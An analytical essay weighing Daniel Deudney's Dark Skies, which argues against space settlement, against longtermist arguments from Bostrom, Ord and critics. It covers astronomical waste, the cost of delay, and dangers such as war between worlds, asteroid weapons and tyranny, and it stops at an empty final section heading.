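# Daniel Deudney's Dark Skies and the longtermist case for a vast future in space

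## What Dark Skies argues

*Dark Skies* (2020) is a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney about whether spreading into space would make humanity safer. Deudney teaches at Johns Hopkins University and works on geopolitics. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he describes the field as the study of how technology and geography together shape politics. His earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), reconstructed republican security theory, a tradition of thought about how people can escape violent anarchy without submitting to a despot. His own answer relies on mutual restraint, modeled on arms control between nuclear powers, and he applies it to space.

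Deudney criticizes what he calls space expansionism. In the Literary Hub podcast conversation *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, he defined it as the view that humans can go into space, should go, and will gain greatly from what they do there. Expansionists may want to explore space on a large scale, mine it, arm it or settle it. The label is so broad that a reviewer for Air University Press could not tell who fell outside it, and wondered whether it included a father who sometimes photographs the Moon through a telescope.

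Deudney concludes on page 381 that ambitious space expansion is "deeply undesirable for humanity and the Earth for at least several centuries" (quoted in Milligan 2024, *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*). His main reason is the threat to human survival. He writes on page 265 that expansion across the solar system will probably lead to very violent war, extreme oppression and "the eventual extinction of humanity".

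Taken literally, this is a postponement. Deudney concedes elsewhere in the book that humanity must leave the Earth in the very long run if it is to survive. According to Law & Liberty's review *Should We Boldly Go?*, he also says that people must first regulate nuclear weapons effectively and stop wrecking the planet's life support. Yet several accounts of the book describe something closer to "never". In The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* (2020), Al Globus of the National Space Society, a group that campaigns for settlement, summarizes the thesis as no settlement at all, or at least none for several centuries. Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* (2022) gives the delay as "possibly forever", and the publisher's description of *Dark Skies* urges readers to "fully relinquish the quest".

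Deudney worries, for instance, that people in distant settlements will evolve into other species and turn on Earth. A hostile species would be no less dangerous in 2500 than in 2200, so the passage of time alone doesn't weaken arguments of this kind. Only a change in politics could make them obsolete, and nobody can set a date for that.

### Settlement as a risk factor

The concept of existential risk makes Deudney's claim more precise. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest example. The forum post *What is existential security?* lists two others, a collapse with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. Any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential would count, so the extreme oppression Deudney fears would too if it never ended.

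Ord also wrote of existential risk factors. According to the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, a risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, while a security factor lowers it. A risk factor need not be able to cause the catastrophe by itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) paraphrases Ord as also including situations that merely leave people less able to respond to a catastrophe. *A critique of The Precipice* gives the example of nuclear war, which humanity might survive but then be too weak to withstand whatever came next.

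Deudney's own wording is stronger than "risk factor". In the 2016 interview he wanted space expansion put on "the list of catastrophic and existential threats to humanity", and Fenwick takes him to mean that settlement is itself an existential risk. But "risk factor" describes most of his reasoning better, because settlement in his account does harm indirectly, for example through a war between worlds or a treaty that lapses under the strain of new rivalries. He also writes, in a passage that *Dark Skies Book Review* (2023) reproduces, that the technologies enabling expansion "also pose so many existential threats". The term does not fit his worry that descendants of another kind will replace humans, because he treats that as an end of humanity, and settlement would bring it about directly.

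The claim can be put formally. Let C be an existential catastrophe and S the large-scale settlement of space over the next few centuries. Deudney holds that

P(C | S) > P(C | not S),

which reads: catastrophe is more probable if settlement goes ahead than if it does not. Advocates who want settlements as insurance for the species hold the reverse. Both can accept that settlement would remove some dangers and add others, because the inequality concerns the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that settlements cut the chance of extinction by pandemic from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and added a 4 per cent chance of extinction by interplanetary war. The total would rise by roughly two points. Settlement would then be a risk factor on balance, even though it had worked exactly as promised against disease.

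Deudney offers no such figures. "Nothing is quantified, ever," Globus complains, though his own table of threats gives rough dates and no probabilities.

### Three programmes for space

Plans for space differ a great deal, and Deudney sorts them into three programmes, each bearing the names of people who championed it.

The von Braun programme is military. Wernher von Braun built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States. The reviewer in Boston Review recounts that he was among the first to propose nuclear-armed orbiting platforms that could strike anywhere on Earth at short notice. The same reviewer places two later projects in this tradition: Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from orbit, and the US Space Force of 2019. According to The New Atlantis's reviewer, von Braun's vision has guided most of the space programmes that governments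 have run.

Deudney names the programme of space settlement after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocketry pioneer who called the Earth humanity's cradle. It includes orbiting habitats, towns on other planets, asteroid mining and remaking whole planets to suit life. It also includes remaking people, through slow evolution or genetic engineering. Deudney also calls the programme "habitat space expansionism", and most of the dispute with writers on existential risk is about it.

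The writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan stand for arms control, scientific cooperation and the use of space for the Earth's benefit. Deudney calls this position "planetary security space expansionism", according to McKenna's *In Search of Global Security* (2021). Sagan loved space exploration but thought settlement was premature, writing "Visit yes, settle not yet."

Deudney's position is very close to Clarke and Sagan's. He calls it Cautious Soterianism, after Soteria, the Greek goddess of safety, and places it between an uncritical love of technology and a blanket fear of it. It rests on a view of Earth as an oasis. According to the publisher's description, he thinks the most important practical finding of space science is that people live on "Oasis Earth, tiny and fragile", surrounded by trillions of miles of lethal emptiness. Many expansionists see this emptiness as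 room to grow, but Deudney concludes from it that Earth deserves nearly all of the attention.

### Missiles as a space programme

Deudney thinks the usual story of the Space Age leaves out its largest programme, ballistic missiles. These missiles spend most of their flight above the atmosphere. With no air to slow it down, an intercontinental missile reaches its target in under half an hour, which is why he calls it "the quintessential space weapon". According to Boston Review's reviewer, Deudney's history starts from this point.

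This speed may leave leaders only minutes of warning, so they have reason to fear that a first strike will destroy their forces on the ground, and therefore to launch early in a crisis. They also have reason to automate the decision, a danger Deudney wrote about as early as 1983. He thinks missile defences, which rely on satellites, tend to make things worse because rivals respond with new weapons. He concludes on page 373 that the most consequential effect of human activity in space so far has been to raise the risk of nuclear war. He also argues that if missiles are space weapons, treaties that limit them are space policy. In the 2016 interview, he rates arms control as the most successful space programme, judged by its contribution to human survival. He was still discussing the militarisation of space in November 2024, in the Novara Media interview *The New Space Race Is an Arms Race*.

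Globus thinks this is guilt by association. Blaming settlement for missiles, he writes, is "a little like attributing tank warfare to the automotive industry". He would reserve the term "space weapon" for weapons based in space. He says the American space programme stopped using ICBMs after its first launchers, and that civilian spaceflight contributed little to missile building. He also argues that commerce dominates the field, since the space economy came to $383.5 billion in 2017, while NASA's budget was about $19.6 billion. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because NASA's budget excludes the military spending that Deudney has in mind.

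Kenneth Roy (2020), a retired engineer, makes a different objection in a review also titled *Dark Skies*. He points out that piston-engined aircraft carried the first nuclear weapons, and that cruise missiles and Russian torpedoes can deliver warheads today without going near space. But a bomber takes hours to cross an ocean, and Deudney's case rests mainly on the loss of those hours. Hypersonic cruise missiles support Roy's objection better, because they threaten to shorten the warning time without leaving the atmosphere.

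Ballistic missiles shorten warning time, but submarines carry them too. A submarine that no enemy can find lets its owner retaliate after any attack, which makes both sides less tempted to fire first. Deudney has described the opacity of the oceans as the basis for such secure forces. Whether missiles have raised the overall risk of nuclear war depends on how this stabilizing effect compares with the lost warning time, and that can't be tested because there was no Cold War with bombers alone to compare against.

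Even if Deudney is right about missiles, his argument about them is not an argument against settlement. It implies that states should get rid of their missiles, which they could do while building towns on Mars. They could also abandon Mars and keep every missile they have. Globus's comparison gets this much right.

The missile history does support a point about foresight. By Deudney's account, enthusiasts celebrated the rocket as a vehicle for exploration and ignored its most important use, as a weapon. Settlers would need much more powerful machines to move great masses between worlds, and he expects the potential for violence in that civilian technology to far exceed that of nuclear weapons. If he is right, a similar oversight would do more harm next time. But his prediction concerns asteroids and interplanetary politics, so it needs evidence beyond the history of missiles.

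### What he would give up and what he would keep

Deudney proposes three kinds of remedy: reversal, regulation and relinquishment. Milligan thinks he relies mainly on relinquishment, the deliberate forgoing of a technology or project. Much of the rest builds on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming territory on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The table combines the proposals reported by Law & Liberty's reviewer and McKenna.

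| Activity | Deudney's proposal |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Abolish them, through a plan called "Zero Ballistic Missiles" |
| Nuclear weapons | Bring them close to elimination and contain the remainder |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Restrain testing and deployment |
| Settlements on Mars and the asteroids | Prohibit them |
| Changing the orbits of asteroids | Forbid any state or company to develop the means alone; give the task to an international consortium |
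| Outer Space Treaty | Extend it to prohibit more military activities |
| Study of the Earth and the cosmos by satellite and robotic probe | Expand it |
| International Space Station | Use it for more joint research |
| Mars missions, lunar bases, removal of orbital debris | Pursue them as cooperative projects between states |

Deudney supports joint missions to Mars but would ban settling it. This is probably because a self-supporting settlement could become a rival power, while a base that depends on supplies from Earth would remain an outpost of Earth. He has no objection to satellites, because he counts near space as part of the planet. He writes that going into orbit means "leaving one part of the planet and entering another" (p. 80).

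Deudney finds asteroid deflection a harder case. He accepts that a large impact could threaten humanity and that people should be able to prevent one. But people who can deflect asteroids away from Earth may also learn to steer them toward it, and he describes the result as potentially the "most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised". Sagan wanted to wait for a world government before developing the technology. Deudney would let a consortium of spacefaring states develop it sooner, under a rule that The New Atlantis's reviewer sums up as "do together, never alone".

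The same reviewer suggests why this might be safer than Sagan's plan. A world government could use the power to punish disobedience, while a consortium's quarrelling members would have to agree before it moved anything. This need for agreement is an imperfect safeguard, since a consortium could grow self-righteous or lose control of its equipment to a faction. McKenna doubts that a promise to act only together would stop a member from defecting, and he finds it hard to reconcile a general restraint on new weapons with developing this one. Still, Deudney's willingness to accept the consortium shows that he will tolerate a dangerous tool under shared control when a natural danger is real and only space technology can meet it.

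Milligan argues that the list would also hold back science, including climate science. Research on Venus helped scientists recognise the greenhouse effect on Earth, and he expects planetary science to be much weaker without the larger infrastructure that expansion would bring. Deudney would keep sending probes, so some of that science would continue. Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, are concerned about a far larger loss. Fenwick faults Deudney for not taking seriously the immense value that a future in space might contain.

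## What is at stake in space, and what a delay would cost

Fenwick's complaint concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called astronomical waste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) notes that the stars are burning now whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people living good lives. Until such a civilization spreads through space, the energy radiates away, and Bostrom counts the lives it could have supported as a loss caused by the delay.

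He estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth, it could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, more than 10¹³ potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

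The number is far larger if people can live as computer simulations. Bostrom cites an estimate from an unpublished 2002 manuscript that computers built around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Computers around one star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds, and computers across the supercluster could run 10³⁸. On these figures, each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

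The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already reached a higher total than Bostrom. His *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a fuller version of the paper Bostrom cites, adds up the light that the supercluster's stars emit in a century and works out how much information very cold computers could process with a tenth of that energy. It then divides by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being, and gets 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, against Bostrom's 10³⁸. Bostrom objected that no known technology comes close to using energy so efficiently. The division also looks doubtful, because Dyson's figure measures a person's complexity rather than the processing a lifetime requires. At Bostrom's rate for the brain, a century of thought takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thousands of times Dyson's figure.

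Bostrom thinks the exact numbers matter little to his argument, so long as they are huge. The argument does depend on three moral premises: the lives are worth living, a good life counts for no less because many others exist, and it counts for no less because it comes later. He thinks the last two could be relaxed slightly without changing the result.

### Why safety outweighs speed

If each second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, humanity seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Ćirković drew roughly that conclusion, warning that too much caution about settling space might already have deprived humanity of a substantial part of its future. But Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, because a delay loses a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Although his title suggests the opposite priority, later writers have mostly followed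 his conclusion. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly.

The trade-off takes one line of arithmetic. Let T be the number of years for which humanity could use the resources of space, and let every year be equally valuable. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of the total. Cutting existential risk by an amount r gains a fraction r, if humanity would otherwise be nearly sure to survive. The two balance when

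d = r × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future in space lasts one billion years, a 10-million-year delay loses 1 percent of it, about as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would gain. This is why Bostrom considers such an increase worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If survival is far from certain, an even longer delay is acceptable, because the postponed future might never have arrived anyway.

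Deudney wants to wait for at least several centuries. At Bostrom's exchange rate, a 500-year delay would lose 500 parts in a billion of the future's value, so reducing existential risk by one in two million would make up for it. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, so removing three millionths of that risk would be enough.

A delay would also mean losing whole galaxies, because the expansion of the universe moves some permanently out of reach each year. But Ord points out in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is only about one part in five billion a year. Over 500 years, that comes to one part in ten million, a fifth of the loss already counted.

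Astronomical waste is therefore no objection to a temporary halt that lowers the total risk by even a tiny amount, though it doesn't support a halt that raises the risk. If settlements would protect humanity as their advocates expect, Bostrom's reasoning favours building them soon for that reason. Deudney's view of the timetable is close to Bostrom's. According to Boston Review's reviewer, Deudney answers people who want to flee the dying Sun by noting that humanity has a few hundred million years to prepare.

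A delay might cost even less than this. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay slides the curve to the right. If something outside human control fixes the end date, humanity gains d years at today's level of value and loses d years at the final level. The cost is about

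(final value per year − present value per year) × d.

The length of the future does not appear in this formula, so the longer humanity lasts, the smaller the share of the future's value lost to a delay. But if humanity's end comes at some stage of its own development, through a technology it invents, a delay postpones the end as well, and 500 extra years at today's level are a gain. Ord models a delay to all progress, whereas Deudney would hold back settlement while medicine and politics went on improving, which should make the waiting years better than the model assumes.

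Delay looks much worse to someone concerned with people already alive, a view Bostrom also considers. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, a loss he compares in scale with poverty and disease. But he gives at least a 1 per cent chance that medical advances will let some of them live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps for billions of years. Anyone who accepts that has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. A 500-year halt would remove most of that chance. This version of Bostrom's argument is the most threatening to Deudney's case, though it depends on a breakthrough in ageing that nobody can promise.

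Others will distrust reasoning that accepts so long a delay for so small a gain in safety. The reviewer of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books fears that people who give the distant future its full weight will become "moral slaves to that future". He notes that their duty to reduce risk grows as they fulfil it. With a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, humanity can expect to last six centuries. Halving the risk adds six more, and halving it again adds another twelve. The same reasoning could keep extending a temporary halt on space settlement. Someone who would wait 500 years for a one-in-two-million gain in the chance of survival should wait another 500 for the next such gain, and so on for as long as any risk remained to remove.

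### A halt that never ends

Unlike a delay, a permanent halt would give up everything beyond Earth. Ord describes what that might be in terms of duration, scale and quality. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a typical species lasts about a million years, and that some have lasted hundreds of millions. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion. People who reached other stars could survive at least a thousand times longer than that, and in *The Precipice* Ord imagines "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds". The Milky Way alone has 100 billion stars. He also thinks people could remove much more of the pain in their lives and spend far more time near what are now rare peaks of experience.

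Ord is less sure about scale than about the other two. He grants in his later chapter that a larger civilization may matter a great deal "or it may not", since philosophers disagree about how to value additional people. Duration alone is enough to show what is at stake. If humanity could last a thousand times as long among the stars as on Earth, it would forfeit 99.9 per cent of its possible lifespan by staying home for ever.

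Bostrom's 2003 paper defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent halt fits the second half of that definition, and it also fits Ord's definition. Under both, people might live well on Earth for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

However, a halt to space expansion would forfeit a vast future in space only if it were irreversible, because later generations could repeal a temporary ban and expand then. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck who reviewed *Dark Skies* for *Science & Global Security* in 2022, says Deudney told him he had not intended a permanent ban. But Deudney's intentions would not determine how long a ban lasted. Crawford worries that humanity may have only a narrow window to gain a foothold in the solar system, and could miss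 it by waiting.

The risk that a halt would become permanent matters far more than the starlight wasted during it. Suppose a 500-year halt had a 1 per cent chance of never ending, because people lost the means or the wish to leave. The expected loss would be about 1 per cent of the whole future, or 20,000 times the loss from the delay itself. To be worth it, the halt would have to lower other existential risks by more than a percentage point. Nobody knows the true chance that a halt would become permanent. A longtermist who wanted to accept Deudney's proposal would therefore care far more about how the halt would end than about whether it lasted three centuries or eight.

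Crawford also expects expansion to enrich science, philosophy and culture, and thinks Deudney largely ignores what people would miss during the halt. This loss is small on a scale of a billion years, but every generation that waited would bear it.

### Digital people and other stars

Fenwick suspects that Deudney neglects astronomical waste because he hardly considers digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. Many of those who expect humanity to settle the galaxy think such minds will do it. Fenwick also reports that Deudney seems to regard other solar systems as out of reach on any timescale worth thinking about. The second belief may explain more than the first. Bostrom's assumptions give these populations, alive at one time:

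| | The Sun only | The Virgo Supercluster |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people | 10¹⁰ | 10²³ |
| Simulated people | 10²⁵ | 10³⁸ |

If people remain biological and stay near the Sun, the population is about the size of today's (top left of the table), and there is almost no astronomical waste. Bostrom's figure is deliberately low, and orbiting habitats might hold many more people, but the stakes would still be tiny compared with his totals. Settling other stars raises the population ten-trillion-fold, even without digital people. So even if Deudney took digital people seriously and concluded that they will never exist, he would still need to answer Bostrom's argument about the stars.

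Digital people would make his position harder to hold, because they would raise the stakes inside the solar system to 10²⁵ lives at a time and make the stars easier to reach. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), describes people who copy their minds onto computers and so escape ageing, keep backups, and perhaps live a year of experience in an hour. He also describes self-replicating probes, each of which would travel to a planet, build a factory there and launch more probes, with no need to keep human bodies alive on the way.

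A vast future in space might not be worth having. Bostrom pictures a sphere of technology growing outward from Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light, and says that the kinds of lives and experiences inside it, "if any", would depend on how the expansion began. If simulated minds felt nothing, the bottom row of the table would not count. He also thinks that a race to settle space could break out and that it would be a poor way to choose those starting conditions, which gives Deudney some support.

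### Descendants of another kind

In *Dark Skies Book Review*, Peter McCluskey summarizes the disagreement: "Where Bostrom sees a future with 10^32 people, Deudney sees 10^32 aliens." Deudney compares the settlers' change into new species with extinction. In a passage quoted by Boston Review's reviewer, he writes that settling space may help life survive, but that for humanity it is "an expensive suicide cult".

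Fenwick considers this one of the weakest parts of the book, since descendants very unlike present humans could still have lives well worth living, and people today might be glad to bring them about. McCluskey is tempted to call Deudney a xenophobe, but admits that the temptation mostly reflects McCluskey's own culture and that people with a still broader idea of personhood could say the same of McCluskey.

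The two sides use different tests of survival. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a new species descended from humans would qualify. He also wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Deudney, by contrast, sees such a transformation as a catastrophe. The choice of test also affects the claim that settlement makes catastrophe more probable. If the end of *Homo sapiens* as a single species counts as a catastrophe, large-scale settlement makes one very likely over the long run, even without war. Otherwise, Deudney has to show that the new species would be dangerous or would live badly.

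Deudney accuses expansionists of an "ascensionist assumption", the belief that the creatures who succeed humans will be significantly better than humans. Evolution does not guarantee this. Bostrom's paper is open to a version of this criticism. He argues that a civilization able to settle the supercluster would probably be able to give its members lives worth living, but it might not do so. Fenwick says only that altered descendants *could* live well. A longtermist who multiplies their number by a positive value also needs some reason to think that they probably would.

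But staying on Earth would not be enough to keep humanity as it is. Species on Earth also change or die out, typically within a million years or so, and people could engineer their children or copy their minds without leaving the planet. Bostrom thinks it would be myopic to expect human nature not to be transformed if humanity lasts a long time. According to McCluskey, Deudney also objects to genetic modification and several other technologies that he associates with expansion. His position is consistent, but it means that on this point he is arguing against changing the human species anywhere, and settling space is only one way that might happen.

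### Measuring catastrophe by lost potential

Some researchers inside the field reject the idea that a modest future on Earth would be a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, writing from two of the field's main research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach. This approach holds that it is good to explore ways of living beyond the human, that the best outcome contains the most total well-being, and that the long-run future has overwhelming moral importance.

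In an example that suits Deudney's argument, Cremer and Kemp imagine humans living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction by nuclear war, because in both cases humanity fails to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp think many people would probably find it unintuitive to treat the two outcomes as morally equivalent. They cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live if humanity never left Earth, more than a million times the present population. Yet someone who adds up well-being across Bostrom's supercluster must treat the loss of all those people as negligible.

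Cremer and Kemp also think few people share the underlying values. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to letting a small group's values decide which dangers everyone should accept.

Ord's definition seems to avoid this, since he leaves "potential" open. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then settle the word's meaning in a period of careful discussion he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp find this circular, because people need some idea of their potential before they can tell what threatens it. They also note how much Ord admires expansion through space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*. The circularity is less serious for extinction, which they accept would end nearly every future anyone might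 want, than for a ban on settlement, which would be a disaster only under some conceptions of a good future.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. They point out that some philosophers think extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it caused, and don't count the people who would never be born as part of the loss. Those philosophers have good reason to care whether a settlement on Mars would make a war of extermination more likely, even though their view gives them no reason to regret that starlight goes unused.

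## Six ways settlement could raise the risk of extinction

Deudney lists six dangers that settling space would create or worsen, and rates each as serious, catastrophic or existential. Globus reproduces the list in The Space Review.

| Deudney's label | Plain name | His rating |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | War between worlds | Catastrophic |
| Natural threat amplification | Asteroids used as weapons | Catastrophic |
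| Restraint reversal | Loosened treaties | Serious |
| Hierarchy enablement | Totalitarian world government | Serious |
| Alien generation | New human species | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | Unknown dangers multiplied | Existential |

Deudney expects settlement to end in extinction, but he rates only two of the six risks as existential. He rates war and asteroid attack, which take up most of the debate, as catastrophic. They threaten the species only if they turn out worse than he rates them or lead to something else that does.

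### War between worlds

Deudney starts from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of any authority that can settle disputes and enforce its decisions. States on Earth already live under anarchy, and he thinks a "solar archipelago" of scattered settlements would too, because distance would make a common government impractical. Life in low gravity and sealed habitats would also change the settlers' customs and eventually their bodies. They would have less in common with people on Earth and might be less reluctant to harm them.

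Deudney expects space to be "extremely offense dominant" (quoted in Law & Liberty's review), meaning that attack would be much easier than defence. Societies without a common government can live in peace if each can protect itself. But if attack is much easier, waiting is dangerous, so even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike first.

Earth would be especially exposed because it lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well. A rocket has to reach about 11 kilometres per second to escape the planet, and a large object that falls from far away hits the ground at least that fast. At that speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as 15 kilograms of TNT. Escaping from the Moon takes only 2.4 kilometres per second. Since energy rises with the square of speed, lifting a given mass off the Earth takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it off the Moon. Settlers could therefore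 drop objects on Earth with far less energy than people on Earth would need to send them back.

The futures researcher Anders Sandberg thinks distance often helps the defender. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, he points out that a missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. In Earth orbit, by contrast, everything is close together and moving fast. He concludes that war looks unlikely on some scales and more likely on others, and that the balance may shift as space travel improves. Distance protects settlers more than it protects Earth, because a habitat can change its orbit, while people on Earth would have to use those months to intercept whatever was coming.

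Globus doubts that settlers would have much to fight over, because space contains so much energy and material. *Space settlement and the time of perils* also suggests that settlements might lack reasons to fight. Globus adds that people in fragile habitats will avoid provoking their neighbours. But fragility could instead encourage attacks, since people who know that one hit would destroy their home have a strong reason to strike first.

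McCluskey complains that Deudney writes a lot about avoiding war but surprisingly little about research on its causes. Deaths in war have declined as technology has advanced. Some leading explanations are that wealth makes people more averse to risk, that conquest has become less profitable, and that young men make up a smaller share of the population. McCluskey expects settlement to have little direct effect on these factors, but expects the accompanying technologies to make people richer and longer-lived, and so less inclined to fight.

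McCluskey also looks at Britain's settlement of other continents. North America eventually became the stronger military power, yet McCluskey counts only about 11 years of war in four centuries of mostly cooperative relations between Britain and its colonies. This record is less reassuring for space settlement, because a war between worlds would probably be deadlier than the War of 1812. If the weapons could depopulate a planet, even one war in four centuries might be too many.

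The British example is stronger evidence against the idea that separation makes enemies. Deudney cites the failure of plans for a British imperial federation to show that scattered settlements would not unite. McCluskey replies that this failure left Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in anarchy, with no government above them, and that hardly anyone finds this frightening. McCluskey thinks the evidence as a whole counts against Deudney on war, but is uneasy about being unable to make a stronger claim.

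Crawford agrees with Deudney that an anarchic expansion would be dangerous, and proposes to prevent it with a federation that includes the settlements from the start. Using one of Deudney's own ideas against him, Crawford argues that the solar system is smaller today than the thirteen American states were in 1787, measured by the time a message takes to cross it. A radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. But police and soldiers would need months to reach Mars, so the federation would depend heavily on its members wanting to belong.

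### Asteroids as weapons

According to Globus, asteroid attacks play an important part in four of the six dangers. Such attacks would be possible because deflecting an asteroid and aiming one are both largely matters of timing. An asteroid heading for Earth will miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late, because Earth moves by its own diameter every seven minutes. To change the arrival time, people need telescopes to find the asteroid, a way to predict its path and something to push it with. They could use the same equipment to make a passing asteroid hit Earth.

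This overlap made Sagan want to wait for a world government. Settlement would spread the skill if settlers moved asteroids for their metal and water. Without a common authority, nobody could be sure where each asteroid was going. Bleddyn Bowen, a specialist in space warfare who reviewed the book for SpaceWatch.Global, notes that somebody could also send an asteroid toward Earth by accident.

Crawford accepts much of this, although he favours expansion. He thinks that if nobody can curb anarchy between the planets, a deliberate strike is almost certainly more likely over the next few centuries than a natural impact that would destroy civilization. But Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at only about one in a million this century. A deliberate strike with a probability of one in 100,000 would be ten times as likely, and would still add almost nothing to his estimate of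 one in six for total existential risk. Deudney's argument about asteroids is a major reason against settlement only if the chance of an attack is high in absolute terms.

Globus argues that making an asteroid hit Earth is much harder than making it miss. A defender can push it almost anywhere except toward the planet. An attacker has to predict precisely how the asteroid will respond to a push, which depends on what it is made of. The attacker also has to allow for small forces, such as the pressure of sunlight, over years of flight. Globus concedes that aiming would become practical one day if an industry routinely moved asteroids. But he expects miners to take their factory to the asteroid and send home only the refined products, which would give them little practice at steering asteroids.

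Some rough geometry shows how much depends on this. Suppose people can shift an asteroid's path by k times the radius of the Earth before it arrives. They could then cause a collision with any asteroid that was going to pass within 1 + k Earth radii of the planet's centre. Compared with the Earth itself, the area they could draw from is larger by a factor of

(1 + k)².

A defence system that could shift an asteroid by one Earth radius has k = 1. It would put three near misses within an attacker's reach for every asteroid that would hit the Earth anyway, so an attacker who used every opportunity would only quadruple the natural rate of impacts. An industry that could shift asteroids by 100 Earth radii would put about 10,000 near misses within reach for each natural impact. The formula ignores Earth's gravity and the chance to push the same asteroid repeatedly, but it suggests that a modest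 defence system is much less dangerous than the traffic of a settled solar system. That fits Deudney's position, since he is willing to let a consortium defend the Earth but opposes settling the asteroids.

Globus also expects defenders to have plenty of warning, because a programme that protects Earth would track all the large asteroids near its orbit and would probably notice a changed path long before the collision. The attacker would have to keep the asteroid on a narrow course for years, and a defender could foil the attack by disrupting that course once. Defenders may therefore have the advantage, at least against this weapon. Globus admits that a spy inside the tracking organization could hide the change, and suggests running several independent tracking organizations.

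He thinks nuclear warheads are better weapons than asteroids. Warheads are smaller, easier to hide and easier to aim, while an attacker might have to wait centuries for a suitable asteroid to pass a particular target. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would use asteroids to win a war, but weaker reasons to doubt that someone prepared to wait would use them to kill everyone.

Roy asks how Earth could protect itself from even one deranged person in control of an asteroid or a starship. He exaggerates when he calls a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light a "planet killer". A 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry the energy of roughly 11,000 megatons of TNT, which is more than all of today's nuclear weapons combined but about a ten-thousandth of the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It would cover the average distance from Mars to Earth in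 about two hours, so Globus's argument about warning, which works for asteroids, fails here. Vehicles this fast belong to a much later stage of settlement.

### Treaties and tyranny

Deudney expects military pressure from nearby settlements to weaken arms control on Earth, as governments that feel threatened abandon the Outer Space Treaty and then the limits on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Globus answers that nobody can predict how treaties will fare centuries in advance, and that it would be unwise to give up settlement for such an uncertain benefit. Treaties also collapse without space settlement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Settlement might add to the pressures that end such agreements, but it is hard to say by how much.

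Deudney's argument about world government rests on a similar fear. If people stayed on Earth, he writes on page 308, a world government "would be alone", with no human enemies outside it to arm against. If people settled space, the government would have to arm itself against outsiders, and could then use that force to oppress its own citizens.

Globus doubts that outside threats make countries totalitarian. He argues that Britain, France and Switzerland faced dangers comparable to those of the states that did become totalitarian, and that North and South Korea developed in opposite directions from very similar circumstances. Crawford adds that a world government would need considerable central power just to deal with problems on Earth, so people would have to guard against it becoming a tyranny whether or not anyone lived on Mars.

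Roy suggests that settlements might overthrow a tyranny that ruled the whole Earth, or force it to moderate. Such a tyranny would otherwise face no foreign power that could do so. This could reverse Deudney's conclusion, because only a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, and settlements could make a world tyranny more likely to arise but less likely to last forever.

The settlements might be despotic. Whoever controls the air and water in a sealed habitat has enormous power over everyone inside. Bowen finds Deudney too pessimistic about extinction but thinks tyranny in space is "all too plausible". According to McCluskey, Deudney's main evidence is that ships are never democracies. McCluskey counters that eighteenth-century pirate crews governed their ships democratically. But unlike pirates, who could usually leave a captain they disliked at the next port, settlers on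 Mars might have nowhere to go.

### New species and unknown dangers

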